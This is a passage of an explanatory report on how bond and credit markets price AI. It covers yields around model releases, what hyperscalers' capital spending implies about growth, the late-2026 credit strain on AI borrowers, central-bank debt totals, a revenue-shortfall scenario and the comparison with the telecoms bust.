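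Open and closed models use similar technology, so it would be strange if one brought doom or bliss closer and the other delayed it. Investors may instead expect the two kinds of model to distribute AI's gains differently. If a few developers keep the best models to themselves, the profits go to their shareholders, and the explanations based on inequality and excess saving both apply. If everyone can use the models, more workers and firms may benefit, and more firms may borrow to invest in AI, which would raise interest rates.

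The pattern may also be a coincidence. Each group has only about two dozen releases, and the evidence for a rise around open ones is weaker than the evidence for a fall around closed ones. Andrews and Farboodi found the falls concentrated around releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, but Björkegren found no clear difference between those releases and ones that pushed forecasts back. His sample ends in August 2025 and is nearly half open models, while theirs includes only developers whose flagship models are closed. Until there are more releases to study, the movements are better evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI than of what they think it will do.

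### What the spending implies about growth

Capital expenditure suggests more optimism about AI, though it reflects the beliefs of managers rather than bond investors. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) asked how productive AI would have to be to justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. These companies spent $155 billion on capital equipment in 2022. Their actual and forecast spending for 2024 through 2027 totals $2,452 billion.

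They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so $155 billion of yearly spending was enough to maintain $620 billion of capital. They then suppose that AI's productivity jumps by some factor, and that companies want to multiply their capital by the same factor. If I is total spending over the four years, K is the original capital and d is the share that wears out each year, then:

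Factor = (I/K + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d) = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The companies are therefore behaving as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive. If spending in 2027 stayed at the 2026 forecast of $755 billion instead of rising to the estimated $1,090 billion, the factor would be about 2.4.

AI accounted for only about 3% of output before the boom, so even this jump adds little to the economy by itself. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance.

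| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Weighted by these probabilities, the extra GDP is about 26%. The spending data support only the first jump. Wachter and Wachter looked at industry forecasts and then chose the 50% chances to represent maximum uncertainty. The two lower rows therefore reflect that assumption more than the companies' spending.

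Even the first jump assumes that managers are not wasting their shareholders' money. They could be caught up in a bubble, as telecoms companies were in the late 1990s. The companies could also be competing for a market that only one of them will win, and their combined spending would then overstate what they expect AI to earn in total. When Wachter and Wachter treated each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, the factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Much of Oracle's spending serves OpenAI, so its high figure may reflect OpenAI's ambitions more than Oracle's own view of AI.

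In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but with risk aversion of 3 the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The rise is small because nobody knows when the jumps will come, and people save more in case they don't. The extra return on shares rises by three percentage points. Wachter and Wachter say their method understates the full effects. Still, real yields could stay close to where they are even if investors expect large gains from AI, as long as they think those gains are very uncertain.

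### Matching beliefs to prices

No single price is enough to tell whether investors believe in transformative AI, but different beliefs would move long-term yields and share prices in different combinations. The following table lists the most likely combinations.

| What investors come to believe | Long-term real yields | AI companies' shares |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will soon make most people richer | Rise | Could rise or fall |
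| AGI will enrich a small group of owners | Fall or stay flat | Rise |
| AI may soon cause extinction | Rise | Fall |
| AI is a profitable product but will not transform the economy | Hardly change | Rise |
| Growth will be fast on average but very uncertain | Rise slightly | Could rise or fall |

Share prices could rise or fall in the first case because investors discount future profits at a higher rate when interest rates rise. Suppose dividends grow as fast as the economy, and investors want a return four percentage points higher from shares than from bonds. If growth rises from 2% to 4% and γ is 1, the interest rate also rises by two points and share prices don't change. If γ is 2, the rate rises by four points and share prices fall by about 22%. AI companies' share prices would do better if those companies earned a growing fraction of the economy's profits.

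High AI share prices and moderate real yields fit the second and fourth cases best, and could also fit the last. They fit badly with a widely held belief that AGI will soon make nearly everyone rich, or that it will soon kill everyone.

If AGI lifted long-term interest rates by three points, a 40-year Alphabet bond that pays 5.5% would lose about a third of its market value, even if Alphabet became far more profitable and never missed a payment. A lender who expects the first case, in which AGI raises growth for everyone, should therefore prefer short loans, such as the five-year ones secured on chips. A buyer of the longest bonds is betting that Alphabet will survive for decades and that AI will not raise interest rates much.

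## The credit strain of late 2026

Between October and early December 2026, the price of insuring AI companies' debt repeatedly hit record highs. Investors kept lending to these companies but charged the weaker ones far more. Companies outside AI were hardly affected, and the average spread on American investment-grade bonds was still under 0.8 percentage points at the end of November.

Central banks changed their view too. In February, the Federal Reserve's economists were less concerned about technology companies' debts than about share prices (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). By November, the Fed devoted part of its *Financial Stability Report* to those debts. Of the 23 market contacts surveyed for the report, 87% named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring.

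### From October to December

AI shares had already fallen sharply in July. In the autumn, the weakest borrowers ran into trouble first, and CoreWeave's shares fell 15% on 14 October. Westbrook reported in *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* that the price of insuring against default had reached record levels for Oracle, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, though Oracle cost much more to insure than the others.

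Alphabet's weak third-quarter results set off another rise in credit swap prices at the end of October, and those for Broadcom and SpaceX reached records. The table uses figures from Westbrook and from Business Standard's *Credit swaps for tech companies reach records amid supply concerns*. The last column again assumes that lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar.

| Borrower | Date | Yearly cost of insuring $10m of debt | Implied chance of default within five years |
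|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 29 October | $84,000 | 7% |
| Broadcom | 29 October | $175,400 | 14% |
| SpaceX | 29 October | $266,500 | 20% |
| Oracle | 14 October | $288,000 | 21% |
| SoftBank | 14 October | $424,000 | 30% |
| CoreWeave | 14 October | Over $1,000,000 | Over 56% |

Hedging and thin trading probably inflate these percentages, as they did for Oracle. Trading in swaps on the ten largest cloud companies and chip makers rose more than eightfold in 2026, to $176 billion by late October. The Corner's *Tech giants’ CDSs trigger warnings over AI debt* puts average trading in swaps on 16 technology companies at about $638 million a day in the second quarter, which is still thin.

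Investors also worried about how many more bonds were coming. When Oracle announced on 28 October that it would raise only $20 billion more, the price of its swaps fell by the most in nearly nine months. Its customers' ability to pay had not improved, so the expected supply of new debt must have been a large part of their concern, although borrowing less also makes Oracle less likely to default.

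Political opposition added to the risk in November. Schroeder reports that public concern about AI was a central issue in the midterm elections and that data centres faced opposing ballot measures. *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom* (Hill, 2026) reports that on 13 November a US bank regulator listed opposition to data centres among the credit risks for banks, along with opaque funding and hardware that quickly loses value. If opponents block a half-built site, its lender has financed land and equipment that may never earn rent.

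Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November over matters in his private life. AI shares then swung wildly, led by Nvidia's. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week and later recovered part of it, according to 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. But Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that major share indices fell only 4% to 6% over three months.

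The report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target set off more selling on 4 December and raised the cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt to about $385,000, a third more than in mid-October.

### Who could still borrow

Three of the borrowers that investors worried about most raised about $46 billion between them in November and early December.

| Deal | Amount | Interest above the benchmark | Main source of repayment |
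|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's notes | $10bn | Up to 3.35 points | Oracle, which depends on OpenAI |
| Notes for SpaceX's chips | $32bn | 3.45 points on the largest class | SpaceX's lease payments |
| CoreWeave's loan | $4.35bn | 3 points | Meta's contracts |

All three paid about four times the average investment-grade spread. At that price, Oracle's notes and CoreWeave's loan each attracted orders for more than twice the amount being raised.

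Brill reports that lenders also became stricter, wanting faster repayment, better protection in leases, more collateral and finished buildings rather than construction sites. Some companies shelved bond sales, and some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. The next large test may come in early 2027, when the banks plan to sell up to $21 billion of bonds to help pay for Anthropic's Broadcom chips.

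### Why the official totals differ

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have published several measures of AI debt, which cover different things.

| Total | Published by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Over $680bn | Federal Reserve | Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October |
| Over $1.1tn | Federal Reserve | Public debt of this kind outstanding in October |
| Over $800bn | Federal Reserve | All debt on seven companies' balance sheets, expected by the end of 2026 |
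| Over $3tn | Federal Reserve | The same companies' future leases, contracts and guarantees |
| Just over $4tn | Bank of England | Six companies' debts, leases, contracts and guarantees |

The $680 billion is new borrowing in one year, while the $1.1 trillion, from the Chinese financial news service Yicai, is the total still owed from all years. Most of the $3 trillion is not debt. The Fed's seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. The Bank of England leaves out the chip makers Broadcom and Nvidia and adds SpaceX, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The Bank's figure also includes debt, which accounts for much of the difference between $3 trillion and $4 trillion.

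Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's figure from the seven companies' filings for about the end of June. The total came to $3.18 trillion:

- $1.93 trillion of contracts to buy chips, energy and other supplies
- $1.14 trillion of leases that had not begun
- $115 billion of guarantees and backstops for other companies

Guarantees were only about 4% of the total, but they are growing fast. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a campus SB Energy is building in Ohio. Alphabet's guarantees and backstops rose from $51.4 billion in June to $98.5 billion in September. Those two changes alone would bring the guarantees to about $267 billion.

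The Fed adds up payments at face value, no matter how far in the future they are due. A company that owes $5 billion a year for 20 years adds $100 billion to the total, but at an interest rate of 6% those payments are worth only $57 billion today. Comparing the $3 trillion total directly with debt therefore overstates the size of these obligations.

Some money also gets counted twice. Suppose Meta orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $3 billion of components to make them. Adding both companies' orders gives $13 billion, even though Meta's $10 billion already covers the components. The Bank of England avoids this overlap by leaving out the chip makers. Adding the Fed's debt figures to its $3 trillion would also count Meta's Hyperion campus twice, as the bonds that paid for it and as Meta's guarantee, which exists largely to repay those bonds.

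Both central banks' totals leave out the developers' own promises, which come to about $1.65 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies expect to use the developers' payments to meet their own commitments. The International Monetary Fund has warned that share prices, debts and promised revenue could fail together. Neither total measures that risk, because adding up obligations doesn't show how likely they are to fail at the same time.

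### If a developer's revenue falls 30% short

If OpenAI's revenue in 2027 were $73.5 billion instead of the $105 billion it has forecast, and stayed 30% below its plan after that, investors in its suppliers would lose money before anybody missed a payment. Oracle's investors already lost money this way on 4 December, when its bonds and shares fell because of a much smaller shortfall.

OpenAI's shareholders would absorb the first cash losses. The missing $31.5 billion is about a quarter of what OpenAI held in September, so the company could keep paying its suppliers for some time. Its take-or-pay contracts protect suppliers well only until the company runs short of cash.

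If investors then refused to put in more money, OpenAI would have to ask its suppliers to accept less. If it cut each supplier's payments by 30%, Oracle would lose $18 billion of a possible $60 billion a year. That loss is more than twice Oracle's yearly interest bill. Oracle would still owe rent on the data centres, and their developers need that rent to repay about $56 billion of bank loans.

A lender with a claim on chips would have more protection. For example, a loan on the same terms as CoreWeave's May 2026 loan might have income at the minimum of 1.35 times debt payments. If running costs take 38% of revenue, as they do at CoreWeave overall, a 30% fall in revenue would cut the income left for lenders by nearly half, to about 70% of the debt payments. The loan's cash reserve could cover the shortfall for about six months. After that, lenders would have to rely on CoreWeave's guarantee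 or on renting the chips to someone else.

Guarantees would move some of the losses to stronger companies. Nvidia must pay on its Ohio guarantee if a specified tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying, and OpenAI is due to rent space there. The guarantee takes effect only as the leases begin, so a default in 2027 would probably cost Nvidia far less than $105 billion. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI would lose value at the same time.

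The remaining losses would fall on the people whose savings funded the debt. Pension funds, insurers and mutual funds own many of the investment-grade bonds. The riskier debt often belongs to high-yield bond funds, insurers and private credit funds, which lend to companies directly. If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, many insurers would have to hold more capital against its bonds or sell them at a bad time.

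The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of that and banks recovered 60 cents on the dollar, the banks would lose about $40 billion. That default rate is a severe assumption, because much of the exposure is to companies as strong as Microsoft.

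Forced selling could spread losses further than the defaults themselves. A hedge fund that owns $500 of shares with $100 of its own money has only $50 left after a 10% fall. To return to five dollars of shares for each dollar of its own money, it has to sell $200 of the remaining $450, which pushes prices down again. Richter reports that Barr is more worried about such sales than about direct losses on AI debt. By the Fed's measure, hedge funds are using more borrowed money than at any time since its records began in 2013.

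| Step | Already observed | Assumed here |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue falls short | Nearly 20% below an internal target in November | 30% below plan, for years |
| Prices of suppliers' shares and bonds fall | Yes, on 4 December | Larger falls |
| OpenAI pays its suppliers less | No | New investors refuse to help |
| Lenders have to find new users for chips | Older chips rent well in a shortage | Rents fall when a large customer leaves |
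| Guarantors pay | No | Tenants default |
| Hedge funds have to sell | Yes, in AI shares in July | Sales spread to government bonds |
| Insurers, pension funds and banks take losses on defaults | No | Guarantees and collateral are not enough |

A large fall in share prices could damage the economy even if no borrower defaulted. In July the Bank of England estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce UK output by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

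### Comparison with the telecoms bust

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, but internet traffic grew much more slowly than they expected. Many went bankrupt between 2000 and 2002, including WorldCom, whose bankruptcy was then the largest in American history. The Fed compares the cloud companies' capital expenditure and borrowing since 2020 with the telecoms cycle that began in 1995. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*, Barr said the AI totals had not yet passed those of the telecoms boom but might soon.

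Suppliers financed their customers in both the telecoms and AI booms. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent to new telecoms companies, then lost both the loans and the customers. Nvidia and Broadcom mostly buy shares or give guarantees instead of lending. They are also far more profitable than Lucent was, so they could survive larger losses. But a guarantee requires little cash until a tenant fails, which makes it easy for a supplier to promise too much.

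The clearest difference between the AI buildout and the telecoms bust is unused capacity. After the bust, most of the fibre in American long-distance networks was "dark", or unused. AI chips are in such demand that CoreWeave can rent out old ones for more than it originally charged. This is good evidence of demand today, but companies are now building for 2028. New equipment made the fibre glut worse by letting each strand carry far more traffic, and more efficient models could similarly lead to a glut of AI computing if usage grew more slowly.

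The largest AI spenders have also relied less on debt than the telecoms companies of 2000 did, because until 2026 they could pay for most of their building from profits. But the industry as a whole depends more on debt than its largest spenders do. CoreWeave, which has heavy debts and no older business, looks much more like a telecoms company of 2000 than Alphabet does.

Fibre lasts for decades, so whoever bought it cheaply from a bankrupt company could wait for traffic to grow. An AI chip may be worth little after five years, so lenders who seize chips can't wait long for demand to recover. But chips' short lives would also shorten a glut. If companies stopped buying and chips wore out evenly over five years, half the existing capacity would be gone in two and a half years. Buildings and power lines last longer, and Barr warned that in some places the extra electrical capacity could stay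 unused for years, as dark fibre did.

### Reasons for calm and for worry

One reason for reassurance is that most of the Fed's $3 trillion consists of large, profitable companies' own orders and leases. Moody's points out that long leases leave many of the risks about future demand with the tenant rather than with the project and its lenders. Large banks also have plenty of capital. Investors have been charging weak borrowers much more than strong ones, which suggests they are paying attention to the risk.

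The case for concern rests more on future borrowing than on existing debt. Goldman Sachs expects the five largest cloud companies, including Oracle, to sell $400 billion of bonds in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026. The Bank of England's figure for 2026 is already more than $305 billion, or about 8% of investment-grade issuance, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank probably counts SpaceX, which Goldman does not.

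Forecasts that include other borrowers are larger. JPMorgan estimates that companies could borrow $4.1 trillion for AI capital expenditure between 2026 and 2030, an average of $820 billion a year. Morgan Stanley expects private credit to supply about $700 billion for data centres between 2026 and 2028. Both estimates appear in ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. Banks that make such forecasts also earn fees from arranging the debt, but the companies' spending plans are consistent with their forecasts.

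Borrowing on this scale could make credit more expensive for other borrowers. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. By November the Bank thought AI companies' demand for funds might be large enough to push up real interest rates worldwide.

Private credit funds are also becoming more selective about AI projects, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029. The large cloud companies' cash flow will probably be lowest in 2027, when they will be competing with those borrowers for the same lenders' money.

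The reassuring case is stronger for the cloud giants. An extra percentage point of interest on $400 billion of new bonds would cost them $4 billion a year, less than Alphabet earns from Google Services in two weeks. The worried case is stronger for companies like CoreWeave, which has nearly $11 billion of debt due in 2027. Replacing all of it at 16% instead of its current average of 7.9% would add about $890 million a year in interest, more than its annualized third-quarter operating profit.
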